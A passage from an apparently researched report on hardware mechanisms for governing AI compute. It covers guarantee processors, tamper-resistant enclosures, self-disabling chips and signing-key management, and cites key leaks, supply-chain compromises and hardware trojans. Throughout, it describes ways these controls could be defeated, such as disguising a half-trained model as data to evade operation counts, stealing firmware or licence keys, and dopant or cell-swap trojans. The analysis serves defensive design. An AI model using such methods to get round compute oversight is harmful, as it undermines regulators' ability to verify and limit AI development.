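Design effort and reliability look like more serious obstacles than chip area. Petrie concedes that thousands of blocks could complicate the chip's layout and that a flawed block could stop a licensed chip. Adding blocks raises that second risk for honest owners. If each of 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in service, about 1% of chips would contain a failed block.

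### One processor in a sealed box

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes flexHEG, a design that concentrates control in one enclosure containing an AI chip, its memory and a "guarantee processor" through which all data enters and leaves. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work.

An off-switch only counts operations, but a guarantee processor runs programs, so signed updates can change its rules. It can also inspect the chip's work and sign a statement about it, for example that training a model took fewer than 10^25 operations, without revealing the model or the exact figure.

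Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, work out how such a count could cover many chips:

1. Each guarantee processor starts a session with a new identity number and a count of zero.
2. When its chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches a log of every chip that contributed to the data and how many operations each had performed.
3. The receiving processor merges this log with its own, keeping the higher figure for each chip.

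Separate log entries prevent double counting. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. A single running total would count the first 2,000 twice and reach 5,000, but the log gives the correct 3,000. For a million chips, the log would be about 30 megabytes, much less than the gigabytes that AI chips normally exchange.

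A developer might evade the operation count by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back disguised as training data. To prevent this, the guarantee processor could block large amounts of outside data until an auditor had vouched for the data or a set delay had passed. If each run could use at most 10^26 operations and its results had to wait three months before re-entering, ten successive runs totalling 10^27 would take at least 30 months. This rule would restrict the job-splitting that defeats ordinary meters, but only on chips with guarantee processors.

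Encrypting everything that leaves the enclosure takes computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an H100 would use about 3% of its capacity to encrypt traffic on its fast links to other chips, and 11% to encrypt traffic with its own memory. The 11% for memory traffic is a good reason to keep the memory inside the enclosure.

The guarantee processor is much easier to audit than a chip full of security blocks. It can be small, separate and open source, and inspectors can compare randomly chosen samples with the published design. Petrie and Aarne also suggest installing three processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority's answer. The AI chip can remain a black box, because everything it sends or receives has to pass through the guarantee processor.

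The disadvantage is that an attacker who gets through the enclosure has only one target, or three. Ansari calls the guarantee processor a single point of failure and notes that nobody has published how much performance a chip loses when all its traffic passes through it. An exploitable bug in the processor's firmware would be a class break that leaves the enclosure intact.

Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the easiest place for outside developers to start, because it already handles traffic between servers and data centres can replace it without redesigning the AI chip. But an attacker could disconnect a separate card more easily than a circuit inside the chip, so a safeguard on the card depends even more on the enclosure.

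### How enclosures detect tampering

Enclosures have protected small cryptographic devices for decades. Petrie and Aarne review the main methods that could carry over to AI chips:

| Method | How it works | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Seals and cameras | Opening the enclosure leaves a mark or a recording | Somebody has to inspect them |
| Sensing mesh | A fine conductor winds through the wall, and cutting it changes its resistance or capacitance | Needs a battery when the power is off |
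| Radio sensing | An object inside the enclosure changes how radio waves travel through it | Tests of the cited prototype used only metal probes |
| Physical fingerprint | The device derives a secret key from tiny irregularities in the wall, and damage changes the key | Reading the key can take seconds |

A physical fingerprint, technically called a physically unclonable function, needs no battery and stores no key while the device is off. When the device uses the key, though, the key has to pass through ordinary circuits, which an attacker might probe. A mesh can respond to tampering within milliseconds. Designers can combine the two and add sensors for light, radiation, voltage glitches and sudden changes in temperature.

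AI chips are much harder to enclose than the older devices because they produce so much heat. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. An air-cooled enclosure needs openings, which designers might fill with metal foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path for a tool. A liquid-cooled enclosure could use a closed loop that passes heat to a second loop at the enclosure wall.

Repairs are another problem, since a box that technicians open regularly gives an attacker opportunities and excuses. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training run for Llama 3, which used 16,000 H100s and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. At that rate, a hardware fault would interrupt a rack of 72 chips about once a month, although a restart would presumably clear many of these faults. Manufacturers could include spare chips so that a sealed rack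 keeps working after a few failures.

A larger enclosure is quicker to design because it does not have to fit closely around a particular chip, but one breach exposes everything inside. The largest such enclosure is the data centre itself. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes tamper-evident cameras that outside parties could access. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic entering and leaving a whole cluster instead of trusting a processor inside it. This approach still needs physical protection, and the paper identifies physical security and attack testing as the main technical challenge at the scale of a real data centre.

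### Published attacks and prototypes

FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic devices, has four levels, and the highest requires an enclosure that responds to tampering. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale at that level, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them. That is encouraging but limited evidence of their security, because the makers disclose little about the defences and outsiders have had few chances to study them.

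Researchers extracted a key from an older IBM device, the 4758, by misusing its software commands while leaving the enclosure intact. The attack did not test the strength of the mesh, but it applies directly to flexHEG, because a sealed guarantee processor with faulty software would be just as vulnerable.

Seals have a worse record. Petrie and Aarne cite research showing that attackers could defeat some Cold War seals. They think state attackers could probably get through the best enclosures available today, though nobody has a good estimate of the cost per device. The $1 billion project could open only 1,000 enclosures at $1 million each, but 100,000 at $10,000 each.

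Prototypes have not yet produced that figure. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) reported work on a proof of concept that uses off-the-shelf parts and costs under $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. Its builders did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. The start-up TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware that, according to a recruitment notice by jonathan h on the forum LessWrong, prevent even nanometre-sized changes to the chip. A talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) presented a form of tamper protection as suitable for immediate deployment. These are developers' own descriptions, and the important test is whether a skilled team with time and spare units can defeat the protection.

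Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes one such planned test, an 18-month project to fit verification equipment to two servers with eight H100s each. A government-funded institute will attack the system, including by physical tampering, without showing Lucid its plans beforehand. The partners have agreed to publish both failures and successes. Lucid acknowledges that 16 chips are far smaller than a frontier cluster and that the result will not be secure enough for a treaty. It also reports that a progress review by the engineering company Amodo rated physical security and audits "not on track".

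Commercial demand may speed up the work, because AI developers want to stop thieves from copying their models. Experts surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked a tamper-resistant module for model parameters eighth in importance among AI security measures. Such a module succeeds if it erases the model before a thief can read it. Erasing the model would not stop an owner from using the chip afterwards, so a governance safeguard may need a stronger response.

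### Leaving evidence or disabling the chip

If a regulator only needs to verify how a company or state uses its chips, a tamper-evident enclosure can be enough. The seals do not have to be perfect, because a violation that matters involves many chips. Suppose an owner tampers with 1,000 of 10,000 chips and inspectors examine 50 at random. If they recognise a tampered enclosure only half the time, they have a 92% chance of finding at least one. If the owner tampers with just 100 chips, the chance falls to 22%.

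Evidence of tampering has little effect on a state that breaks an agreement openly. To stop that state from using its chips, the enclosure has to disable them before anyone can remove the safeguard.

Erasing a chip's secret keys stops it from signing reports, but it can still calculate. To disable the chip as well, designers could encrypt its firmware with a key that is erased when someone breaks the enclosure, so that the chip could not restart. Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker would then need only one unencrypted copy of the firmware to restart every chip, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

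Some proposed safeguards would physically damage the chip. An antifuse is a tiny gap that a high voltage turns into a permanent connection. Designers could scatter thousands or millions of them through a chip that works only while certain ones remain open. Antifuses have to be part of the chip's original design, but a bank of capacitors that sends a destructive surge through the chip could be added to existing boards. The most experimental option is nanothermite, a material that burns hot enough to destroy the circuits beneath it.

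Self-disabling chips would expose honest owners to losses from false alarms. If false alarms destroyed one chip in 1,000 each year, an owner of 10,000 chips would lose about ten a year, worth $300,000 at $30,000 each. A mistaken shutdown by an off-switch does less harm, because a chip that stops for lack of a licence can resume when it receives a valid one.

A saboteur who could trigger the tamper response remotely could destroy a rival's AI chips in one attack, which would do far more damage than occasional false alarms. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that no message or firmware update could set it off. Physical sabotage would still be possible. Some enclosures would react to sudden temperature changes, so someone who disrupted a building's cooling might be able to trigger many of them at once. A saboteur could also use a hidden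 trigger installed at the factory.

Some early versions might use a milder response. Petrie and colleagues suggest that simple sensors could make a server wipe its memory and, optionally, the code it needs to start. The owner could probably restore that code with enough effort, so the wipe would be more likely to delay a determined state than to stop it. But a false alarm would do less damage.

### How long deployment would take

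CNAS gives 18 months to four years for development, and Ansari cites another four years for roll-out, which makes five and a half to eight years in total. Petrie and Aarne reach a similar total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. They allow one to four years to change all the leading chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier development.

Both estimates start when chipmakers begin serious work, so each year of delay makes completion a year later. As of April 2026, Ansari knew of no working prototypes. If chipmakers began in December 2026, Petrie and Aarne's estimate would put completion between mid-2030 and late 2034, and the longer estimate cited by Ansari would put it between mid-2032 and late 2034. AI tools may shorten design work, but they would do less to speed up manufacturing or the replacement of chips already installed.

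The replacement period depends on how fast the stock of chips grows. Petrie and Aarne use a finding by the research institute Epoch AI that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips was growing 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, today's chips would provide about 11% of the total after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9. If growth slowed, perhaps for lack of electricity, they would remain important for longer. Today's chips would also keep working without the new safeguards, so a hoard of them could still be useful to anyone trying to avoid the rules.

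Adding equipment to existing servers would be faster. Petrie and Aarne propose a programme that would cost $10 million to $100 million and take a total of at least 50 to 90 person-years of work. They think deployment could follow within two to four years if the equipment proves easy to integrate. They aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies are building this decade. That date is no longer realistic, because independent testing is planned on only two servers. Tamper-evident enclosures could come first, since Petrie and Aarne expect seals, locks and cameras adapted from existing technology to take one to three years.

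## Corporate compromise: whoever holds the keys

An attacker who obtains a signing key, or the help of someone who has one, does not need to attack the hardware with a laser or ion beam. A chip with thousands of security blocks will still run for anyone who can sign its licences, and a sealed guarantee processor will load any rules that carry the right signatures.

Two signing keys matter most. The vendor's firmware key authenticates new code, and the regulator's licence key authenticates permissions to run. Where the safeguard is in firmware, the firmware key is more powerful because its holder can rewrite the licence check, whereas the licence key's holder can only grant use under the existing rules.

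### Failures that leave the chip intact

A dishonest engineer at the vendor could slip a flaw into a release, and a colleague could sign it without noticing. The flaw could let chips keep running when they should stop, or it could shut down chips in legitimate use. If a driver causes the shutdown, the data centre can reinstall the previous driver. If firmware causes it, rollback protection may block that repair, because the harmful release can also raise the minimum version the chips will accept. The owner then has to wait for the vendor to sign another release.

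Fixed circuits limit this kind of damage best. A bad firmware release could still stop a chip with Petrie's security blocks from working, but it could not remove the restrictions they enforce, because no update can alter the blocks. FlexHEG's guarantee processor accepts updates, so its firmware is as exposed as any other.

A regulator's employee who takes a bribe to license the wrong company does less harm. Software, firmware and silicon checks would all accept the genuine licence, but each licence names one chip and grants a limited allowance. With Petrie's example licences, which last about six and a half days, keeping 10,000 chips running for a year would take about 560,000 licences. An auditor comparing licences with approvals could hardly miss that many.

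A thief with a copy of the licence key could write the same 560,000 licences without leaving a record at the regulator. How long the stolen key works depends on where the matching public key is stored. A cloud provider can replace a public key in its own software the same day. A vendor can replace one in firmware with a new release, but an owner who benefits from the theft will not install it. Nobody can replace a public key that is part of the chip's wiring, as in Petrie's off-switch, so the stolen key keeps working for the life of the chip.

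A government might also order a vendor to sign a release, or order a regulator to grant or refuse licences. Fixed circuits limit the first kind of order, since a vendor cannot rewire chips it has already sold, but they do not limit orders about licences.

### The theft from Nvidia

In February 2022 thieves broke into Nvidia's network. The company confirmed that they had taken employsee credentials and proprietary information and begun leaking it, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*. Have I Been Pwned's *NVIDIA Data Breach* lists more than 70,000 employee email addresses and scrambled passwords among the data, and notes that hackers later recovered many of the passwords.

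The group that stole data from Nvidia called itself Lapsus$. It claimed to have taken a terabyte and released about 150 gigabytes, including two code-signing certificates that criminals later used to sign malware. The main official account, the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), names Nvidia only in its footnotes.

Windows uses signing certificates to decide whether a driver is genuine. The two stolen NVIDIA certificates had expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018, but Windows still accepted expired certificates for drivers, as HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* reported.

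Revocation was slow. Microsoft keeps a list of drivers that Windows must refuse and distributes it with security updates, but adds a driver only after somebody notices and reports the misuse. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* describes a driver, built to shut down antivirus programs, that carried one of the leaked certificates on 20 September 2022, almost seven months after the theft. The certificate had been revoked by then, so the driver would presumably have been most useful on computers without recent updates.

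Sophos found 11 related drivers, seven of which carried genuine signatures from Microsoft's approval programme. Sophos could not say how the attackers obtained those signatures. Whatever the method, a company with good control of its key can still sign something harmful.

Lapsus$ does not seem to have compromised the firmware on Nvidia's chips. The group threatened to publish more data unless Nvidia removed its cryptocurrency mining limiter, and Sophos quotes it as demanding an update "for all 30 series firmware". Lapsus$ would not have needed to ask if it could sign Nvidia's firmware itself. When the threat failed, the group offered to sell a way around the limiter for $1 million and a share of the proceeds. The Cyber Safety Review Board could not establish whether anyone paid.

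The case is more worrying because Lapsus$ had limited resources. The Board describes it as a loosely organised group with several juvenile members that had none of the previously unknown software flaws state hackers often use. If such a group could steal certificates from the leading vendor of AI chips, a regulator should assume that a state would have a better chance of stealing the firmware key.

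### Leaked keys on other machines

Two cases from the personal computer industry show what happens when firmware keys leak. The first involved the platform key, the top-level key in secure boot on most PCs and servers, which determines which other keys the machine trusts. American Megatrends, which supplies basic firmware to computer makers, included test keys with its code and expected its customers to replace them. Many manufacturers shipped the test keys anyway, even though some were labelled "DO NOT TRUST".

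According to *PKfail* (2024), by the firmware security company Binarly, someone who probably worked for a manufacturer published the private half of a test key on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, with only a four-character password protecting it. Anyone who had the key could get past secure boot on machines that trusted it. Binarly listed almost 900 affected device models and found 22 untrusted keys. More than 10% of the firmware images in its collection contained one, and the earliest of these images dated from 2012. Owners who later uploaded firmware to Binarly's free scanner found the same problem in servers, cash machines and voting machines.

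The platform key is in rewritable memory, so a firmware update can replace it. The CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) reports that Supermicro said it had fixed the problem, Fujitsu confirmed that some of its data-centre servers were affected, and Intel replied that it no longer supported the products in question. Microsoft and its partners released a tool that replaces the key directly. All of these repairs depend on the owner wanting secure boot to work.

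The second leak came from MSI, a maker of computers and motherboards, which acknowledged a data breach in May 2023. Binarly (2023) found that the stolen data included firmware signing keys for 57 products and keys for Boot Guard, an Intel feature that checks a PC's first piece of firmware. Binarly counted 166 products with affected Boot Guard keys, although Duo's *Intel BootGuard Firmware Signing Keys Found in MSI Data Leak* gives 116. Binarly's *Dissecting Intel's Explanation of Key Usage in Integrated Firmware Images (IFWI)* concludes that Boot Guard may also be ineffective on certain machines from Intel, Lenovo, Supermicro and many other companies.

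The manufacturer burns a fingerprint of its public key into fuses, and Boot Guard relies on that fingerprint. "Keys are very hard to revoke or change," Binarly's founder, Alex Matrosov, told Duo.

| Leak | Where the machine keeps its record of trusted signers | Known extent | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia certificates, 2022 | Operating system | Two certificates | Blocklist in Windows updates |
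| American Megatrends test keys | Rewritable firmware memory | Almost 900 device models | New firmware, or a tool that replaces the key |
| MSI Boot Guard keys, 2023 | One-way fuses | 116 or 166 MSI products, plus other makers' machines | No general replacement on existing machines |

None of these keys controlled an AI chip, but the pattern should carry over because AI chips also use fused keys. The deeper a key sits, the harder it is for an owner to replace, and for the vendor to replace after a leak.

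### Protecting a key and checking what it signs

The usual way to protect a signing key is a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that creates the key internally and never lets it out. Staff send the module a file and receive a signature. A thief who copies everything on the company's computers still does not get the key, so a module would have prevented the GitHub leak. But the module cannot distinguish a legitimate release from a malicious one, so an attacker who takes over an authorised employee's account can use it to sign malicious releases.

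Petrie also recommends separate licence keys for different batches of chips. If a regulator oversees a million chips in 100 batches, one stolen key unlocks 10,000 chips instead of all of them. This only helps if the keys are stored separately, because a thief who finds all 100 in one place can take them all. Binarly found computer makers doing the opposite, using the same key for desktop and server products.

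To limit misuse by insiders, a vendor can require one employee to write a change, another to review it and a third to authorise the signature, then install the release on a small share of chips before the rest. But a vendor that needs to fix a dangerous flaw overnight will want a faster procedure, and an attacker will look for that procedure first.

Reviewers read source code, but the chip runs a file compiled from it. An attacker who controls the computer that does the compiling can add something no reviewer sees. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code gets a bit-for-bit identical file, so several organisations can compile a release separately and compare hashes before anyone signs it. The vendor has to show them the source code, and the comparison won't catch a subtle flaw that reviewers missed in the source.

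An update log addresses a different danger, a special release that only one customer receives. The vendor adds each release's hash to a public list that nobody can edit without detection, and the chip rejects any release that comes without proof that it is on the list. The proof is short because the log combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one value remains. For a log of a million releases, the chip needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, to check that its release contributed to that value.

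A dishonest log operator could keep two versions of the log, one for the public and one for the target. To prevent this, the chip can require that several independent witnesses have signed the log's current value. The log still does not stop a harmful release, and it helps only if somebody examines the entries. If a vendor logs hashes without publishing the code, outsiders learn that a release exists but not what it does.

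### Requiring several signatures

A chip can also require more than one signature, for example from any two of the three holders whose public keys it stores. Alternatively, the holders can each keep one share of a single key and compute an ordinary signature together, so the chip needs no extra circuits. That key should never exist whole in one place, because anyone who saw it there could have copied it.

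Suppose attackers have a probability *p* of compromising each keyholder, and the three cases are independent. They can sign if they compromise exactly two holders, which can happen in three ways, or all three:

*P* = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

If each key independently has a 5% chance of failing, the two-of-three rule fails 0.725% of the time (0.7125% for exactly two keys failing plus 0.0125% for all three). That is about one-seventh the failure rate of a single key.

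The same formula applies to loss. If each holder has a 5% chance of losing a key or refusing to use it, a two-of-three rule leaves the honest holders unable to sign 0.725% of the time. Other rules trade one risk for the other:

| Signatures required | Attackers can sign | Honest holders cannot sign |
|---|---|---|
| One key, one holder | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 0.0125% |
| Any two of three | 0.725% | 0.725% |
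| All three | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| Any three of five | 0.116% | 0.116% |

The 5% is only an illustration, and the holders' independence from one another matters more than the exact number. Three holders who buy the same model of security module, or approve whatever the vendor sends them, can all fail together.

### When a government gives the order

Legal compulsion is the clearest way to lose independence. If all three keyholders are companies in one country, that country's government can order each of them to sign. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it does so and all three obey, which makes failure certain. The overall chance of failure is then 5% + 95% × 0.725%, or about 5.7%, slightly worse than the 5% for a single key without compulsion. Moving one keyholder abroad does not help, because the two that remain are enough to sign.

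Governments have tried to make companies sign software for consumer devices. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into a dead gunman's iPhone. The phone would run the software only if Apple signed it. Apple contested the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in. The courts never settled whether the government could have forced Apple to sign.

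An update log would make such an order harder to keep secret, since the chips would reject any release missing from the log. It would not make the order unlawful or help a company resist it. To resist, a company would need the required signatures to come from several countries, so that no single government could compel them all.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose an arrangement of this kind for flexHEG. A small group of major states or blocs would act as approvers, and the guarantee processor would accept new rules only if every approver had signed them. No state could then loosen the rules for itself or tighten them against a rival. The weakness is that the rules could be updated to meet a new danger only as quickly as the most reluctant approver agreed to sign.

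### Lost and withheld keys

Chips that need a licence to run will stop if nobody can issue one. Petrie warns that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the licence keys would disable the chips permanently. The defence is to keep encrypted backups in several countries, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen. Licences that last for days would keep the chips running through a network outage, and couriers could carry requests and replies on storage devices if the outage lasted longer.

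A keyholder may also withhold its signature to extract a concession. Aarne and Petrie would give each firmware release a limited life, perhaps three months, so that everyone has to move to the latest rules. If each release needed unanimous approval, any one state could block the next one and let all the chips expire. In the worst case, a state that had secretly found a way round the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign, shutting down everyone else's chips while its own kept running.

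Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a smaller number of approvers extend the life of the existing release without changing its rules. If one signature is enough, no state can coerce the others by withholding its own, but a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes this harder, although two of three blocs could then combine against the third. Another option is to keep each approver's key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature and never signs two conflicting releases. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of that system to further research.

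For licences, the proposal reverses the threshold it uses for rules. A signature from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running, so disabling it would take agreement among all of them. This protects owners well against a hostile government but weakens the off-switch. If any of five states can license a chip, and each has an independent 5% chance of licensing one that the other four want to stop, there is about a 23% chance that the chip keeps running. A state would also license its own secret project. The scheme is better suited to stopping thieves and terrorists, whom no major state wants to supply.

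Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that whoever controls such a system could use it for political ends. A government that issues licences could refuse them to a critic's company, for example. They favour agreements that only verify how chips are used, since these give governments no new power to turn anything off. Where enforcement is necessary, they would confine it to specialised AI chips and leave small clusters free to run anything. Some controls also leave less room for discrimination. Requiring chips to be near an approved server gives the server's owner some control over where they are, but no way to single out one customer's chips.

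### The dispute over the H20

Fear of remote control has already caused a dispute over Nvidia's H20, a chip the company made for Chinese data centres to comply with US export rules. In 2025, after the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia (PC Gamer, *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia*) and demanded documents about an alleged backdoor (CPO Magazine, *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips*). The regulator's grounds were that US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology", according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025).

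Nvidia denied it completely. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its chief security officer, David Reber, also argues that nobody should build such functions. Congress was considering a bill to require location checks at the time. Reber calls a built-in kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and a single point of failure that hackers would exploit. Nvidia accepts optional software that customers control, such as monitoring and diagnostic tools.

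Reber's main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but gave the government a way to obtain the keys. Researchers found flaws in it, and Reber argues that the government's access alone was enough to undermine users' confidence.

The regulator's public case was weak, because its quoted statement named no expert and described no test. The regulator may have had in mind the designs for location checks and off-switches that researchers in the United States had published, but a published design is not evidence that a chip contains the feature. Chinese engineers could test for one kind of off-switch themselves by running H20s without a network connection for several months, since a chip that needs new licences would stop. A hidden function triggered by a particular command would be much harder to find.

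Nvidia's denial concerns its own product, and outsiders cannot fully check it. It is consistent with Ansari's finding, the following year, that no working prototypes of on-chip governance mechanisms existed. But the denial describes only the chips as they are, and a firmware update could change them. Nvidia signs that firmware, and Petrie had earlier proposed that a vendor use such an update to add a licence check to existing chips. An owner who feared this could refuse new firmware, but would then miss security repairs.

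Advocates of off-switches can fairly reply that Reber's strongest language is about secret backdoors, whereas they propose published designs that outsiders could inspect. The Clipper comparison is also imperfect, because Clipper existed to give the government access to private communications, whereas an off-switch only has to stop a chip. The two still overlap somewhat, since Petrie's security blocks would route or process some of the owner's data, and Petrie lists secret leaks through them as a risk that the design must prevent. The warning about a single point of failure is harder to dismiss. The leaks from MSI and the American Megatrends test keys support it better than Clipper does, because in those cases companies lost control of keys that hundreds of products depended on.

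Advocates answer that warning by proposing to require consent from several states, and the arithmetic supports this as long as the states are independent. Nobody has yet tried it on a working chip. It also doesn't fully answer Nvidia's objection, because Reber wants the user's consent and a treaty provides only the consent of governments.

The proposal to accept a licence from any major state would largely address China's complaint. If China held one of the keys, it could keep every H20 in the country running whatever Washington decided. The United States could then not use the off-switch to enforce its export rules there.

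## Supply-chain interference and chips nobody can fully inspect

China's regulator had no way to check Nvidia's denial about the H20, and even Nvidia could not have been certain of every circuit in the chip. Nvidia designs its chips, but other companies manufacture them, and chip designers commonly license parts of a design from outside firms. Someone at any of these companies could alter a safeguard before the chip reached its owner.

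### From design block to data centre

*Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023) describes how a chip design changes form on its way to the factory. Engineers describe the circuits in a specialised programming language and add licensed circuit blocks. Design software converts the description into a list of logic gates, and then into a layout, a map of every transistor and wire. A chip factory, or foundry, prints the layout on silicon discs called wafers, using masks that work like stencils. Other companies package the chips and build servers around them.

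A state or an insider could interfere with a licence check at any of these steps. Earlier changes generally reach more chips.

| Step | Who could interfere | Possible change | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed design block | The block's supplier | Hidden logic in the signature checker | Every chip model that uses the block |
| Design files | An engineer at the vendor or an outside design firm | A second public key that the chip also accepts | Every chip of that model |
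| Design software | The software's maker, or someone who has broken into it | Extra gates added during conversion | Potentially every design it processes |
| Masks | Anyone who can edit the layout files | One small circuit swapped for another | Every chip printed from those masks |
| Foundry | A process engineer, or the state where the foundry operates | Altered transistors | A whole production run or selected wafers |
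| Packaging and testing | A contractor | A substitute piece of silicon, or copied secret keys | A batch or chosen chips |
| Server assembly | The server's manufacturer | An extra component on the circuit board | A batch or one customer's order |
| Delivery | A courier or an intelligence agency | A modified or exchanged server | One shipment |

An attacker who wants to free thousands of chips gains most from the first four steps, because a change there is a class break with no further cost per chip. Interference during delivery is better for spying on one customer. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked describe US National Security Agency staff intercepting network equipment in transit, installing surveillance tools and sending it on.

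*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, places the risk of hardware trojans mainly in design and manufacture, and also considers attackers who work together. The obvious partners in an attack on a governance safeguard are someone at the factory who weakens the chip and a later owner who knows how to exploit the weakness.

### Trojans that researchers have built

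A hardware trojan usually has a trigger, which keeps it inactive during testing, and a payload, which does the damage. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014), in *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, describe an early example by King and colleagues, in which one specially made network message gave an attacker complete control of a processor. That trojan was extra logic in the design code, where a careful reader might have found it. A foundry normally receives only the finished layout, which has little room for more gates, and new wires would show up in photographs of the chip.

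Later trojans needed far less space. A2, a trojan from 2016, was added to the finished layout of a processor. Its trigger was a tiny analogue circuit that stored a little charge each time a chosen wire switched, and it fired only if the wire switched many times in quick succession. An ordinary program with no special rights could cause this switching and then take over the machine. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) calls A2 the stealthiest and most controllable fabrication attack up to that time.

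Becker and colleagues designed a hardware trojan that works by changing a chip's dopants, the small amounts of other elements that manufacturers add to chosen areas of the silicon to make transistors. The wrong dopant in one of these areas can turn a transistor into a permanent connection or a permanent break. The circuit then gives the same output whatever its input, but it has no extra gates and its wiring looks exactly as the designer intended.

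Researchers designed a hardware trojan for a random number generator derived from the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator produces each 128-bit number by encrypting one changing 128-bit value with another. The trojan fixed all the bits of one value and all but 32 bits of the other. This meant altering four transistors in each of 224 storage cells, or 896 in total. The output still looked like random 128-bit numbers, but the generator could produce only about 4.3 billion different ones.

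A chip that used such a generator for its nonces would eventually repeat one, and the old licence for that nonce would work again. An owner who had saved 10,000 licences and could make the chip produce nonces on request would find a match after about 430,000 requests on average. With fully random 128-bit nonces, the owner would in practice never find one.

The generator's self-test did not catch the change. At each start-up, the test runs the generator on known data and compares a 32-bit checksum of the output with the correct value, but an attacker who simulates about two billion settings for the fixed bits can expect to find one that gives the right checksum. The generator's output also passed a standard set of statistical tests for randomness.

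In a second experiment, Becker and colleagues altered an encryption circuit so that its power consumption revealed the secret key to anyone who knew what pattern to look for. The circuit still calculated correctly and was no more vulnerable than before to the common power-measurement attacks they tried. A similar change could expose the key a chip uses to sign attestation reports.

Becker and colleagues used layouts and simulations in both experiments and did not manufacture a chip. They argued that a factory could make the change because some companies already use unusual doping to hide their circuits from people who would copy them. They also reasoned, without testing it, that photographs of the chip would not show the change.

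### What a microscope can find

That last assumption was wrong. *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) examined a chip that used the same doping technique and distinguished all the dopant combinations with an electron microscope. An inspector has to photograph the layer where the wires meet the transistors, however, which can take up to 16 times as many images as a layer of wiring. *CRESS* (2026), a study of attacks that rely on reverse engineering, still states that electron microscopy cannot detect these changes, but the 2014 result suggests that detection is possible, though laborious.

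An attacker can also exploit standard cells, the ready-made circuits from which designers assemble most of a chip. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of cells that look the same but do different things. They used a public set of electron-microscope images from Puschner and colleagues (2023), which covers four chips with feature sizes from 90 down to 28 nanometres.

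They found such pairs on all four chips. In most pairs, the two cells give opposite outputs, so swapping them reverses the result. They used such swaps to design a backdoor that gives a program rights it should not have on a small open-source processor. One person with access to the layout files could make the swaps, and the foundry would then manufacture the altered chip by its normal process.

Look-alike pairs were most common on the 28-nanometre chip. The problem may be worse on AI chips, which have much smaller features and different cell libraries, but the study did not test any. More sensitive imaging might distinguish some of the pairs. As a simple precaution, Dorschel and colleagues suggest identifying the look-alike cells in advance and leaving them out of security-critical designs. Their detection method also found every trojan that Puschner and colleagues had planted in the four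 chips, including those the original study had missed.

Sisejkovic and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had reported a hardware trojan outside the laboratory. This is only partly reassuring, because a good trojan would be hard to find. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) notes that people suspect some commercial processors have backdoors in their random number generators, but that it can be difficult to prove a trojan is present.

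### Repairing software, firmware and silicon

Supply-chain attacks on software and firmware have happened. In 2019, attackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence got into the system SolarWinds used to build Orion, its network-management software. In 2020, SolarWinds unknowingly signed an altered version of Orion and sent it out as a normal update, which up to 18,000 customers installed. SolarWinds issued a clean version within days of the attack's discovery, but finding out what the attackers had done inside customers' networks took much longer.

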